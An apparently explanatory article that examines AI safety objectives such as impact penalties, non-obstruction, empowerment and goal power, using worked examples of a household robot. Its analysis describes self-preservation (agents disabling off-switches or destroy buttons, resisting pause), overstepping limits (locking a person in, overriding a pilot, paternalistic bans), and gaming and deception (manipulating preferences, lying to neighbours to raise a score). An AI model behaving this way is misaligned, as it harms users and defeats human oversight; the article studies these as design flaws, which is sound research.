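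Stepwise inaction avoids both problems, because the agent is penalized for each action only once, when it takes it. But it can underestimate effects that take time. Suppose an agent's only extra goal is to stay on, worth 1 per step, with each later step worth 0.996 times the one before. If it disables its off-switch now, it can expect a total of 250. If it does nothing for one step, it can still expect 249, because it can disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, even though the agent would have been shut down if it had left the switch alone. Turner and colleagues solve this by simulating what happens if the agent goes on doing nothing for several steps, so that the comparison includes the shutdown.

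Even then, doing nothing can be a poor standard. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving along a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee over the seats. Processes that the agent has already started are also a problem. If it turns on a bath tap, it is penalized at that moment for the coming flood. After that, the flood is part of what happens if it does nothing, so the penalty gives it no reason to turn the tap off.

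### What the AI can reach and what a person can reach

The formulas described so far measure what the agent can do. Heitzig and Potham object that neither relative reachability nor attainable utility preservation measures what humans can do.

The difference matters when the robot can do something that Nadia can't. Suppose it locks her in the house and keeps the key. It can unlock the door at any time, so every state in which she is at the office or the library is still reachable *for the robot*. If delays don't count, the relative reachability penalty is zero. Likewise, the robot could move her medicine to a shelf that only it can reach without incurring a penalty. Conversely, if it gave her its only key to the shed, it might incur a penalty for losing access, even though she would benefit.

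In the original proposals, Turner and colleagues wanted the agent to remain useful once its designers had corrected its task, and for that purpose its own abilities are the right ones to protect. If the robot opens the door when Nadia tells it to, then what it can reach is a fair guide to what she can reach. This no longer holds when the robot stops taking instructions, which is when she most needs the protection.

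Designers could count the states the person can reach instead of those the robot can reach. They would then need to predict what she could do in each state, including how the robot would respond to her. For example, they shouldn't count a door as open to her if it opens only when the robot chooses to open it.

### Non-obstruction

Turner later proposed a test of this kind, which he calls *non-obstruction*. It asks whether switching an AI system on leaves people less able to achieve any of a range of goals than they would be with it off. If S is the set of goals, the system passes when

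V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off) for every goal P in S

where V_P is how well a person could expect to do if P were her goal and she pursued it in her own way, given how the AI behaves.

Suppose Nadia can cook soup or curry, and her new robot always makes lasagne, which she can't cook. She is better off with the robot on than off if she wants lasagne, but worse off if she wants curry, so the robot fails. It would also fail if it always made curry, because she might want soup. A robot that buys ingredients and lets her choose what to cook can pass without knowing which dish she prefers.

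*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) analyses non-obstruction formally, along with a condition under which an AI system follows shutdown instructions properly. The non-obstruction test is more useful for judging a system than for building one, because V_P depends on what a person would do to pursue goals she may never have. Designers have to model this, and a model that overestimates her abilities makes the test too easy to pass. For example, if the robot replaced Nadia's front-door key with a forty-step unlocking procedure, she would have lost nothing according to a model that assumed perfect memory.

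Using the "off" case as a baseline can distort the result, as the earlier baselines did. If a rival company would otherwise release a system that kills everyone, almost any AI passes the test, however badly it treats people. If the designers would respond to a failed launch by starting an identical copy, the test compares the system with itself. A more sensible baseline is what people could achieve through their own efforts over a limited period, such as a month, but someone has to decide which efforts and which period.

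The word "every" also makes the test very strict. A system that greatly helps with a thousand goals still fails if it slightly hinders one. Designers could allow small losses, for example by requiring people to keep at least 98% of what they could have achieved on each goal. They would also have to leave some goals out of S. Every AI obstructs the goal that nobody ever switches on an AI, and most people would want a system to obstruct someone whose goal was torture.

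### Counting options

A rule that protects options has to decide how much each one matters. Economists faced this question when they tried to rank *opportunity sets*, the menus of options from which a person can choose. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, show that three plausible axioms leave only one possible ranking:

1. **No choice.** Any two menus with one option each offer the same freedom.
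2. **More is better.** Two options offer more freedom than either one alone.
3. **Independence.** Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

These axioms together imply that freedom depends only on the number of options. Let a, b, c and d be any four options. By the first axiom, {a} ties with {c}, and adding b to both shows that {a, b} ties with {b, c}. {b} also ties with {d}, and adding c to both shows that {b, c} ties with {c, d}. So {a, b} ties with {c, d}, and in the same way all menus of two options tie. By the second axiom, {a, b} beats {a}, and adding c to both shows that {a, b, c} beats {a, c}. Any menu of three therefore beats any menu of two, and repeating these steps extends the result to menus of every size.

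Pattanaik and Xu call this ranking "naive". Suppose, for example, that Nadia can travel only by bus and her neighbour only by blue bicycle. By the first axiom, they are equally free. If each then gets a red bicycle, they are still equally free by the third axiom, independence, even though Nadia can now choose between cycling and taking the bus, while her neighbour can choose only between two colours of bicycle. The axiom fails here because a red bicycle adds much less freedom for someone who already has a blue one.

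Worthless options also count fully, so a bus that goes only to the rubbish tip adds as much to Nadia's freedom as one that goes to her sister's house. Under the first axiom, someone whose only option is a job she loves is just as free as someone whose only option is a prison cell. That is defensible if freedom means only having a choice, but freedom in that sense is a poor guide to how an AI should treat people.

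Other targets count options in much the same way. When outcomes are certain, empowerment and goal power depend only on how many outcomes a person can choose between. Relative reachability also treats every state alike unless designers add weights.

A system that maximises the number of options can therefore raise it by adding trivial variants. Suppose the robot blocks Nadia's way to her sister's house and the market, but puts fourteen numbered benches in the park and lets her sit on any of them. She can still go to the office or the library, so she now has 16 options instead of four. Her score rises from 2 bits to 4, even though she has lost half of the places she cared about.

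Rules against destroying options are harder to cheat in this way. Under relative reachability, new benches can't make up for the loss of the market, and under non-obstruction, the robot fails if Nadia does worse on the goal of seeing her sister.

Trivial variants can still weaken the penalty if the robot's model of the world counts them as separate states. In the ten-state example, losing five states gave a penalty of 0.5. If the model divided the five surviving states into 995 slightly different ones, the same loss would be 5 out of 1,000, and the penalty would be 0.005. If trivial details divided every state equally, the lost share would stay at one half, but designers can't assume that a learned model will divide states so evenly.

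### Weighting the options

One fix is to measure how different the options are from one another. Two bicycles would then count for little more than one, while a bicycle and a bus would count for more. The designers have to decide which differences matter. Two chicken dishes with identical ingredients are near-duplicates to a nutritionist, but not to a Muslim diner if only one is halal. A more varied set can also contain fewer options. A choice of working either 5 or 60 hours a week covers a wider range than a choice of any whole number from 20 to 40, yet most people would probably find the second more useful.

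Gaballo and Savaglio (2013) add that people offered diverse options won't necessarily choose differently from one another. Everyone in a democracy may freely choose the same thing, and a government could force people to live differently. An AI that judged freedom by how varied people's lives looked could misjudge both cases.

The other main repair is to value options by what people might reasonably want. Nehring and Puppe (1999), in *On the multi-preference approach to evaluating opportunities*, build on a result by the economist David Kreps to rank menus using several possible preferences at once. A simple version is

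value of a menu = Σ wᵢ × (the best score that preference i gives to anything on the menu)

where wᵢ is the weight of preference i.

Suppose Nadia might want exercise or to stay dry, and each possibility has a weight of one half. A bicycle scores 10 for exercise and 0 for dryness, and the bus scores 0 for exercise and 10 for dryness. A menu with the bus and a red bicycle is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10. A menu with two bicycles is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, the same as a menu with one. The fourteen benches would also add almost nothing, because few things she might plausibly want depend on which bench she sits on.

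Deciding which wants to include is difficult. If the list covers every conceivable want, the trivial variants count again, since somebody might want to sit on bench seven. If it covers only common wants, an assistant could close the only place of worship that a small religious group uses and record almost no loss. A designer has to interpret "reasonably" so that it excludes bench seven but includes the place of worship, and can't determine where to draw that line from any amount of information about the world. The designer must also judge how to weight the wants, which determines how much of one an assistant may sacrifice for another.

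Attainable utility preservation already uses a list like this, since its extra goals stand in for possible preferences. Turner and colleagues generated those goals at random, which avoided choosing between them but treated arbitrary differences as equally important. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from human feedback. Designers would then still have to find out what people value, but this is easier than goal inference because they need to know which losses would matter to people in general, not where Nadia wants to go this morning.

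## Power as the ability to reach many possible goals

Ranking Nadia's options by what she might want requires a list of wants and a weight for each. Heitzig and Potham also start from a list of possible goals, but give every goal the same weight and ask how reliably a person could attain it. Their inspiration is the economist Amartya Sen's *capability approach*, which judges how well people are doing by what they can do and be.

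The August 2026 paper revises a measure that Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. In the earlier version, the robot assumes that people prepare for the worst it might do without breaking its commitments. The newer version works with any model of how people behave and derives more of its formulas from axioms.

### One person's power

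A *goal* here is a set of states. "At my sister's house by nine" includes every state in which Nadia is there in time, whatever the weather. For each goal on the list, the robot estimates Nadia's *capability*, C:

- C = 1 if the goal already holds.
- C = 0 if the world has reached a final state in which the goal doesn't hold.
- Otherwise, C = γ × the average of C over the possible next states.

C is the probability that Nadia would attain the goal if she pursued it, reduced for delay because γ is slightly less than 1. If γ is 0.99 and she has an 80% chance of reaching her sister's house after ten steps, C is 0.8 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.72. The robot calculates C from a model of how she would act if she had that goal, including any mistakes she would make.

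Goal power combines her capabilities into one number:

**goal power = log₂ Σ C^ζ**

The sum runs over every goal on the list, and ζ is a number greater than 1 that sets how much reliability matters. If Nadia can attain k goals for certain and no others, her goal power is log₂ k.

The table shows the effect of chance when ζ is 2 and delays don't count. Every state must belong to at least one goal, so being at home already counts as one attained goal and adds 1 to each sum. The last column gives her empowerment over where she ends up.

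| Nadia's choice | Sum of C² | Goal power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The library or the market, each for certain | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1.58 bits | 1 bit |
| A bus that goes to the library or the market at random, or one that goes to the office or her sister's house at random | 1 + 4 × ¼ = 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Two buses that each go to the library or the market at random | 1 + 2 × ¼ = 1.5 | 0.58 bits | 0 bits |

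When the two buses serve different places, an observer who sees where Nadia ends up can tell which bus she took, so her empowerment is the same as when she picks her destination. Her goal power is lower because she can't count on reaching any particular place. When both buses serve the same two places, her choice of bus makes no difference, but her goal power stays above zero because she still has an even chance of reaching either place.

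### What the axioms decide

Heitzig and Potham's axioms for capability require only some kind of average over the possible next states, which leaves the exact formula open. Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest version and call this choice pragmatic because stronger axioms would be hard to defend.

Their axioms for goal power are much more restrictive:

| Requirement | What it forces |
|---|---|
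| The names of goals don't matter, more capability always means more power, goals that are equally attainable in two states don't affect which state ranks higher, and unreachable goals count for nothing | Power depends on a sum, over all goals, of some function of C |
| Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | The function rises more and more steeply |
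| Reducing every C by the same factor doesn't change any ranking | The function is C^ζ, with ζ greater than 1 |
| When two parts of life don't interact, power over both is the sum of power over each | Power is the logarithm of the sum |

Two of these requirements are easy to dispute. If the names of goals don't matter, a goal for each numbered bench in the park adds as much to Nadia's power as a goal for each place in town.

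The preference for reliability can also reduce people's options. At ζ = 2, two goals that each have a 70% chance of success together add 0.98 to the sum, while one certain goal adds 1. If a robot could guarantee that Nadia can reach the library by cutting off the market, it would score slightly better by doing so, even though she would no longer have a choice of destination.

Heitzig and Potham argue for ζ = 2 from symmetry. If the goals divide the possible outcomes into k groups, a person who can choose any group with certainty has log₂ k bits of power, and with ζ = 2, a person whose group is picked at random has −log₂ k. This symmetry is mathematically neat, but it isn't evidence about how much reliability people would give up for a wider choice.

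### Adding people together

The robot also needs a single score for everyone's power at a given moment. Heitzig and Potham use

**aggregate power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × goal power)**

where the sum runs over people and ξ is a positive number. The quantity 2^(−ξ × goal power) works like a person's shortfall. With ξ = 1, somebody with 0 bits has a shortfall of 1, somebody with 1 bit has a shortfall of ½, and somebody with 10 bits has one of about 0.001. The robot raises the aggregate by reducing the total, so it gains far more by helping people who have very little power.

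Several axioms lead to this formula. Everyone counts alike, more power for anybody is an improvement, and people whose power is the same in two states don't affect which state ranks higher. Adding a person with unlimited power changes nothing. These axioms force a sum over people. The exponential follows if, in addition, reducing all capabilities by the same factor never changes a ranking, and either of two further conditions holds:

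- Moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one is an improvement.
- Some losses to one person are too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to make up.

This limits when gains to others can make up for taking away a person's last remaining choice. Suppose that one person and k others have 1 bit each, and the robot cuts the first person to 0 bits. Before the cut, the total shortfall is (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ). Afterwards, the first person's shortfall alone is 1. If k ≤ 2^ξ − 1, the total before the cut was at most 1, so no gain to the k others, however large, can make up for the loss.

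With ξ = 1, this protects a person against only one other. Two others could outweigh the loss if each of them rose above 2 bits. With ξ = 10, it protects a person against 1,023 others. Protecting each person against everyone else in a world of eight billion would take a ξ of about 33. At that value, a gain of a tenth of a bit for one person with 1 bit would outweigh everyone else falling from 10 bits to 3. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such strong aversion to inequality might seem extreme, and appeal to the idea that everyone has some minimal individual rights.

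The formula also encourages the robot to share resources. If a person's power in bits is proportional to her money, and there is enough money for 10 bits in total, then at ξ = 1 an even split between two people leaves a total shortfall of about 0.06, while giving everything to one of them leaves a shortfall of about 1.

It does much worse when the number of people can change. An extra person adds a shortfall unless her power is unlimited. Two people with 1 bit each have an aggregate of 0 at ξ = 1, while three have −0.58. If designers added children to the sum at birth, the robot would have a reason to discourage births. If they removed the dead from the sum, a death would raise the score, so the designers would have to keep counting people after they die. Heitzig and Potham expect questions of population ethics to arise "in very large contexts", but this one arises with three people.

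### Time, chance and soft maximisation

Aggregate power describes a single moment. To judge an action, the robot needs a long-term score:

**long-term power = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣᵗ × 2^(−η × aggregate power at time t))^ρ]**

Here E is the average over possible futures, and γᵣ sets how much the robot discounts later moments. The number η penalises power that rises and falls over time, and ρ penalises uncertainty.

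Suppose there is one person, the robot looks at two moments without discounting, and ξ, η and ρ are all 1. If she has 2 bits at both moments, her shortfalls add up to ¼ + ¼ = 0.5. If she has 1 bit and then 3, they add up to ½ + ⅛ = 0.625. The first case scores better, although both average 2 bits.

The axioms don't require this caution. For both time and uncertainty, they allow a formula that penalises variation, rewards it or is neutral. Heitzig and Potham choose the cautious formula in both cases because they want the robot to even out people's power over time and reduce uncertainty.

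The robot then chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βᵣ × score), where the score is in bits and βᵣ sets how strongly the robot favours higher-scoring actions. With βᵣ = 5, an action that scores one bit higher is 32 times as likely.

Soft maximisation gives only limited protection against errors in the measure. If the robot overrates a harmful action by 10 bits, the odds of it choosing that action are multiplied by 2⁵⁰. Even when the scores are right, a robot choosing between two actions 3 bits apart would take the worse one about once in 32,769 decisions, or roughly every nine hours if it made one such decision a second.

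Designers could instead use long-term power as a limit, much like the rules that stop an agent from destroying options. In one version, the robot infers its current user's goals and serves them, but it may take an action only if people's expected long-term power would be at least as high as if their present power lasted forever. Heitzig and Potham warn that a similar rule, which forbids any fall in long-term power, might leave the robot with no permissible action.

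### How goal power relates to empowerment

In a world that lasts one step, goal power is at least as high as empowerment if each outcome is a separate goal, ζ is 1, and the person always takes the action most likely to attain her goal. For larger values of ζ, Heitzig and Potham prove the same bound for a version of empowerment that penalizes unpredictable outcomes. The bound can fail if the person makes mistakes, because mistakes reduce goal power but not empowerment.

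Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a bound in the other direction, which holds for any finite horizon when the goals are mutually exclusive. If a person can attain each of two such goals with 90% probability, she must have at least 0.53 bits of empowerment. High goal power therefore guarantees some empowerment, but the converse does not hold.

In one example, a person has four possible goals, and a robot decides whether her actions work towards those goals or operate seven switches irrelevant to all of them. Over three steps, the switches give her 9 bits of empowerment, while control over the goals gives her 3.70, so a robot that maximised her empowerment would choose the switches.

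Nadia's lamp shows why the model of her behaviour matters. The switch that obeys her 90% of the time and the reversed one both give her 0.53 bits of empowerment. If her only two goals are for the lamp to be on and for it to be off, and its current state doesn't count as a goal already reached, the working switch gives her log₂(2 × 0.9²) = 0.70 bits of goal power at ζ = 2. The reversed switch gives her log₂(2 × 0.1²), or about −5.6 bits, if she keeps using it in the ordinary way. If the robot's model assumes that she has learned to use it in reverse, both switches give her 0.70 bits.

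### Menus and confirmations

Heitzig and Potham work out how their robot would behave in several very simple situations. One is a robot that decides how many options to offer. An assistant that maximised empowerment would offer as many as possible, since its score takes no account of mistakes. Heitzig and Potham assume that a person picks the option she wants with a probability e^β times as high as that of each other option, so she makes more mistakes as the menu grows. If each option attains a different goal, the best number is

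k ≈ (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the robot would offer 19 options, which give her 2.40 bits. Five options would give her 1.80 bits, and a hundred would give her 1.51.

However, she would get what she wanted from the menu of 19 only about 53% of the time, which most people would call overwhelming, compared with 83% from a menu of five. Raising ζ to 10 would cut the menu to two options, and she would choose correctly 95% of the time. The result also assumes that every extra option is equally distracting. This isn't true of a library catalogue, where a reader can find one book among a million because the entries are in order.

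The robot may also ask for confirmation. Suppose Nadia wants it to do either A or B, and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The robot can act on her first order, or wait until she has confirmed it a set number of times. If she contradicts herself, they start again. Each question takes one step, γ is 0.99, and the robot considers only her power at that moment.

| Answers required | Chance of the right result | Capability after delay |
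|---|---|---|
| 1 (the order alone) | 90% | 0.891 |
| 2 (the order and one confirmation) | 98.8% | 0.964 |
| 3 (the order and two confirmations) | 99.9% | 0.958 |

The robot therefore asks twice, once for the order and once to confirm it. A third question would prevent a few more mistakes, but the delay would be slightly worse than those mistakes. If Nadia were more patient, with γ at 0.999, the robot would require three matching answers. An assistant that maximised empowerment would have no reason to ask, because it would ignore her mistakes, and one that discounted delays would obey immediately.

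### Commitments

People can plan better if they know what a robot will do. Suppose the robot intends to clear the shed by eight, but Nadia thinks there is a 50% chance that it will. If she wanted to visit her sister, she would take a taxi, which arrives in time on 70% of days. If the robot commits to clearing the shed, she can rely on her bicycle and get there every time. The commitment raises her capability from 0.7 to 1, even though the robot does what it would have done anyway.

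Heitzig and Potham prove that committing to such a plan is never worse for the robot's score, and usually better. They assume that the robot fully maximises its score, that the commitment is binding, that there is one perfectly rational person who believes it, and that none of her possible goals concerns whether the robot commits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would have no reason to make commitments, because empowerment doesn't depend on what a person believes.

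A robot can rarely explain its whole plan, so Heitzig and Potham also consider one with a few buttons that it can label. It would choose a behaviour for each button so that together the buttons served as many of the person's possible goals as they could, as well as they could. The person could then give it instructions without it having to guess what she wanted.

Social norms help in a similar way. If most people keep to the right on a busy path, a robot that keeps right makes everyone's plans easier to carry out. Heitzig and Potham hypothesise, but do not prove, that their robot would follow such norms and a simple empowerment maximiser would ignore them.

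### Pausing and destroying the robot

A robot whose goal is to increase human power has a reason to keep working, because people lose power when its help stops. It also has a reason to let them pause it, because being able to decide whether it runs is a form of power. Heitzig and Potham study a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one to pause it and one to destroy it. The person's power is y bits while the robot works and x bits while it doesn't, plus one bit for each enabled button.

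They find that, for most settings, the robot disables the destroy button because it can't restore the lost power later. It leaves the pause button on unless it expects people to pause it too often or considers its help too valuable. In their example, its help raises a person's power from 90 bits to 100, and the robot leaves the pause button on if it expects to be paused for less than about one step in eleven.

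That figure looks far too generous. The proof scores a person's y bits using a power of y, but the formula for long-term power requires the exponential 2^(−ξηy). With the exponential, and with ξ and η both 1, the robot accepts the pause button only if it expects to be paused for less than about one step in a thousand. If its help were worth only 2 bits, the limit would be about one step in three. The general conclusion still holds, but the robot becomes much less willing to accept the pause button as it becomes more useful.

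The robot also relies on its own estimate of its usefulness. People have most reason to pause a robot when its model of the world is wrong, but the same error may lead it to treat its help as indispensable. A robot that had misjudged the boxes against Nadia's shed might disable the button because it wrongly predicted that this would benefit her.

An assistant that maximised her plain empowerment over a single long horizon would leave both buttons on, for the same reason it would leave a cliff unfenced. If it also tried to keep her empowerment high at every later moment, it would face much the same trade-off as Heitzig and Potham's robot.

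They expect the same reasoning to apply when people might harm themselves. Their robot would give a person something dangerous only if it thought she most probably wouldn't be harmed by it, because an injury would reduce her later power. It would be even more reluctant to give someone the means to harm others.

The robot might also gain more power than the people it serves. For example, it could do research and share all its findings, including some that only it can understand. The score penalizes this only if it reduces human power. The score could also reward the robot for misleading people about how others will behave.

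### What the robot has to be given

To calculate any of this, the robot needs a model of the world, a model of how people would pursue each goal, and a list of possible goals.

The world model must predict the result of every action. Heitzig and Potham assume a finite world that never returns to an earlier state, so a computer can work backwards from the end. For larger worlds, their 2025 paper describes a robot that first learns how people would pursue each goal and then learns its own policy. They expect the first stage to converge but are less certain about the second, because the robot's policy affects the power it is trying to estimate.

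The robot's model of people largely determines whose power appears to grow. If the robot underestimates Nadia's skill on a bicycle, it will judge a clear shed nearly worthless to her. Heitzig and Potham suggest a model that mixes habits, social norms and imperfect planning. They warn that faults in training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models that inflate the robot's score.

The list of goals could come from what language models have already learned about people, which would mostly require data about human goals in general, not about Nadia. But the formula's simple kind of goal fits some aims badly. For example, "never enter the room" doesn't describe a state that a person can reach. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues explain, the robot can represent such a goal only if each state also records what has happened so far, and it can't confirm success until the period being considered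 ends.

Capability also includes goals that would come true whatever the person did. Heitzig and Potham consider treating every possible continuation of events as a goal, which would avoid the need for a separate list of goals. A passenger locked in a train with a fixed timetable can't change anything, but under this approach she is certain to "attain" each stage of the journey. With γ = 0.99 and ζ = 2, a long journey would give her up to 5.65 bits, as much as a free choice between 50 destinations, although her empowerment would be zero.

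Some other weaknesses have partial remedies. Designers could discourage the robot from making people dependent on it by having it assume a small chance of breaking down at every step. They could also have it assume a small chance of turning against people, which would make it cautious about arrangements that would be dangerous if it did.

Designers could let the robot learn something about a person's actual goals and give the likelier ones more weight. The faster it learned, the more it would behave like an ordinary assistant and the less like a robot that treats all goals alike. This seems more practical than having the robot know nothing about the person's goals, but it brings back some of the problems of inferring them.

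### The evidence so far

The 2026 paper's results are theoretical. Its propositions about behaviour concern toy situations with one person, so they don't test the formula for combining many people's power.

The 2025 paper includes one small experiment, in which a locked door separates a simulated person from her goal. The robot doesn't know the goal and treats every open cell of the grid as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that a computer can learn from the score in a tiny world, but not that goal power works better than simpler measures, because unlocking the door also increases the number of cells the person can reach, and the experiment didn't compare the robot with any other assistant.

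Heitzig and Potham promised a companion paper with empirical tests and methods for larger worlds, but it doesn't appear to be out yet. They also called for independent researchers to look for flaws in the whole approach.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, suggest monitoring systems already in use by comparing how often people attain the goal they are pursuing with how often a goal on the list would come about by chance. If people succeed 80% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, and all the goals are equally likely, they must have at least 1.97 bits of empowerment. The method requires a record of which goal each person was pursuing, which Heitzig and Potham's robot was designed to do without. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend it only for monitoring, because a system trained to raise the measured empowerment would corrupt the measurement. They do not claim that either goal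 power or empowerment is a safe objective on its own.

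## How an AI system could manipulate options or game the measure

An assistant can raise a person's measured power in ways she would object to. It might stop her from making decisions she can't undo, or take away things she could misuse. It might also change what she wants or believes, or benefit from mistakes in its estimate of her power.

### Stopping people from committing

Decisions that people can't undo leave them with fewer options. Someone who marries gives up other possible partners, and someone who spends her savings gives up everything else the money could have bought. An assistant that tries to keep as many options open for people as possible at every moment has a reason to prevent both choices.

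A small version of this happened in the lunar-lander study by Du and colleagues. When the empowerment bonus was too large, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, because a craft can still reach many places from the air but none once it has landed.

Jacob Cannell, who proposed aligning AI by having it empower others, defends empowerment with an argument about long horizons. In a comment on *Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”*, a post about his proposal, he writes what a person wants from the future as a sum:

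u(W₀) + r × u(W₁) + r² × u(W₂) + …

Here u(Wₜ) is how good the world is for her at time t, and r sets how much later moments count. Cannell claims that empowerment approximates this sum more closely as r approaches 1. At r = 1, everybody's best plan starts with taking control of the universe.

If r is 0.9 a year, the first ten years carry 65% of the total weight. If r is 0.999, they carry only 1%, so it makes sense for her to spend those years getting into a strong position, whatever she wants to do later.

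With a longer horizon, the AI would also land the spacecraft. Suppose the pilot has 6 bits of empowerment in each minute of hovering and 3 in each minute after landing, and the fuel lasts ten minutes. Over ten minutes, hovering scores 60 and landing scores 30. But a hovering craft crashes when the fuel runs out, killing the pilot, so over an hour hovering still scores 60 while landing scores 180.

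Spending money is a harder case, because a longer horizon makes the problem worse. Suppose Nadia could spend 100 euros on dinner or invest it at 5% a year. Her enjoyment of the dinner doesn't count towards her empowerment, but in fifty years the investment would be worth about 1,147 euros. The same calculation applies every day, so an assistant that maximised her long-term empowerment would never encourage her to eat out just for pleasure. Some spending does buy another kind of power. Dinner with friends, for example, strengthens friendships that she may need later.

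Cannell acknowledges that real people don't have an r of 1, and that empowerment could therefore be a poor guide to what they want in the short term. He also lists as open problems that people care partly about one another and that it is unclear how to combine the power of many people. The short term worries him least, because he expects those wants to be the easiest to learn by ordinary methods. An assistant could then rely on learned preferences to choose tonight's dinner and on empowerment to plan for the distant future.

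This seems better than empowerment alone, but designers would have to decide how many bits a dinner is worth. If they also set r very close to 1, the distant future would outweigh almost any dinner.

The argument also covers only how people gain power, not how they use it. If one person wants to build a school on a plot of land and another wants to build a casino there, both need to buy the land first. Their plans differ once they start building, and from then on we can't infer what either of them wants from what would empower them.

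*Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”* discusses the worry that an AI might "erase all practical differences between you and the maximally longtermist version of you". It suggests that the AI should instead maximise the diversity of states in the universe over its whole history. The AI could never be sure which human choices would increase that diversity, so it would tolerate odd ones, such as going to live alone in the mountains. This protection is weak because it shrinks as the AI learns more, and a very diverse universe could also have no humans in it.

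Goal power handles commitment somewhat better. Heitzig and Potham point out that their robot will eventually carry out an irreversible order, because otherwise the person could never attain the goal behind it. But they add that waiting lets her keep the power to decide for longer. If Nadia is choosing between 16 houses, for example, she has 4 bits of power over where she lives until she buys one, and none afterwards. In Heitzig and Potham's worked example of confirmations, the robot considers only the person's present power. A robot that also counted her power at later moments would have another reason to ask whether she was sure.

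The most extreme commitment is to give up all future options. Defenders of empowerment argue that any well-aligned system would try to prevent suicide, because most suicidal people want their suffering to end and would accept relief that let them live. This argument is persuasive where such relief exists, but it doesn't apply to a dying patient who refuses another operation because she would rather spend her last weeks at home. If the operation would give her more time and more options, an assistant that maximised her empowerment would press her to have it.

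### Taking away dangerous options

Many people support stair gates for toddlers and bans on addictive drugs, even though both remove options. Defenders of empowerment argue that death and addiction remove far more options than these restrictions do, so the restrictions increase people's power in the long run.

For the drug, this reply depends on the person making mistakes. Empowerment is a maximum over every way of choosing, including leaving the drug alone, so putting it on sale can never lower her score. The gate is slightly different because the formula does count the risk that a toddler slips, no matter what he tries to do. But if he would deliberately step off the landing because he doesn't understand stairs, the formula treats stepping off as one more thing he can do.

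An assistant deciding whether to restrict the drug therefore needs to estimate how people will really behave. Suppose Nadia has 16 ways to spend an evening, or 4 bits of power, and the drug adds a seventeenth. The extra option adds log₂(17/16), or about 0.09 bits, each evening. Addiction would leave her only four options, or 2 bits. Averaged over many evenings, a ban leaves her with more power if her chance of addiction is above about 4%. An assistant that puts the chance at 3% would leave the drug on sale, while one that puts it at 5% would ban it.

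That percentage comes from a model of Nadia's weaknesses, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to such models. If she takes the drug every evening, she may be addicted or she may simply like it, and watching her isn't enough to tell which.

One answer is that the assistant should rely on its own knowledge of the world instead of the person's, just as a toddler's beliefs about stairs shouldn't decide whether there is a gate. This is right for toddlers, but a system that knew much more than any adult could treat every adult like one. It might decide that Nadia would not ski, drink wine or leave a steady job if she understood the risks as well as it does.

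Restrictions that people request are easier to defend. If Nadia asks her bank to delay any transfer to a betting site by a week, she has chosen to give up an option for that week. The assistant still has to decide what to do if she changes her mind, as with Alice and the fast food.

### Changing what a person wants

An assistant could also leave every option in place but change the person who chooses between them. Effective empowerment is particularly vulnerable to this because it depends on how she behaves.

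*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that training can raise this kind of score by changing the agent's policy. This is harmless when a robot raises its own score by trying more things, but when an assistant raises a person's score this way, it changes how that person acts.

If Nadia goes to the office every day because she loves her work, her score is 0 bits. Now suppose the robot praises a different place each morning and reminds her of quarrels with her colleagues. After a month, she picks one of the four places at random each day. Her score has risen to 2 bits, although she can't go anywhere she couldn't go before.

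*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* points out that the measure is well defined for any policy, whatever the person is trying to achieve. This is convenient for training, but it means the score can't show whether the new habit suits her.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a related conflict. If a person follows a fixed plan for each goal, her actions add no information once an observer knows her goal, and only randomness in her behaviour would. They therefore call maximising this kind of information and pursuing a goal "opposite activities".

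Designers could avoid rewarding indecision by treating a person's goal as unknown. If Nadia is equally likely to have any of four goals, and each would take her to a different place, her destination provides 2 bits of information about her goal even though she never hesitates. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call this quantity *goal revelation*.

An assistant could game this measure too. In the paper's example, a person has two possible goals, and an interface attains the one she pursues 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, it fails in a way that reveals nothing about her goal, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If somebody rewires the interface so that each goal produces the other's result, goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, but she never gets what she wants. Similarly, a canteen with four dishes could serve each customer every dish except the one she came for. An observer could work out what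 she wanted from the missing dish, so the canteen would score the maximum of 2 bits.

None of the measures accounts for how a person came to want something. Suppose that in one case Nadia chose her work freely, and in another the robot spent a year persuading her that only the office matters. In both cases she goes there every day, so her effective empowerment is zero. She could still go to any of the four places, so her empowerment is 2 bits in both cases. Her goal power is also the same if she would be equally good at pursuing each goal on the list.

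An AI system that maximises people's later power may score higher by changing the people themselves. If it persuaded Nadia to give up her friends and work longer hours, she might be richer and have more options in ten years. The score doesn't distinguish between this and earning the money for her. Defenders reply that a very capable AI would find it easier to earn the money itself. That may be true of money, but persuasion might be the easiest way to achieve other goals, such as stopping a wedding by raising doubts about the groom.

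Designers could penalise every change in what a person wants, but this would also discourage the assistant from introducing her to anything new.

### Changing what people believe

False beliefs usually make people worse at achieving their goals, so a robot that maximises goal power normally has a reason to correct them. Heitzig and Potham concede that their robot might still mislead people about one another's behaviour when accurate beliefs would lead everyone to a bad result.

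Suppose Nadia and her neighbour Omar share a water tank during a drought. Each does better by using more water, whatever the other does. If both use too much, they each have 1 bit of power, and if both save water, they each have 3 bits. The robot could falsely tell each of them that the other checks the meter every night and will cut off anyone who overuses the tank. Both would believe it and save water.

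With ξ = 1, their aggregate power rises from 0 to 2 bits. If the other settings were also 1 and lying differed from telling the truth in no other way, a robot with βᵣ = 5 would be about a thousand times as likely to lie as to tell the truth.

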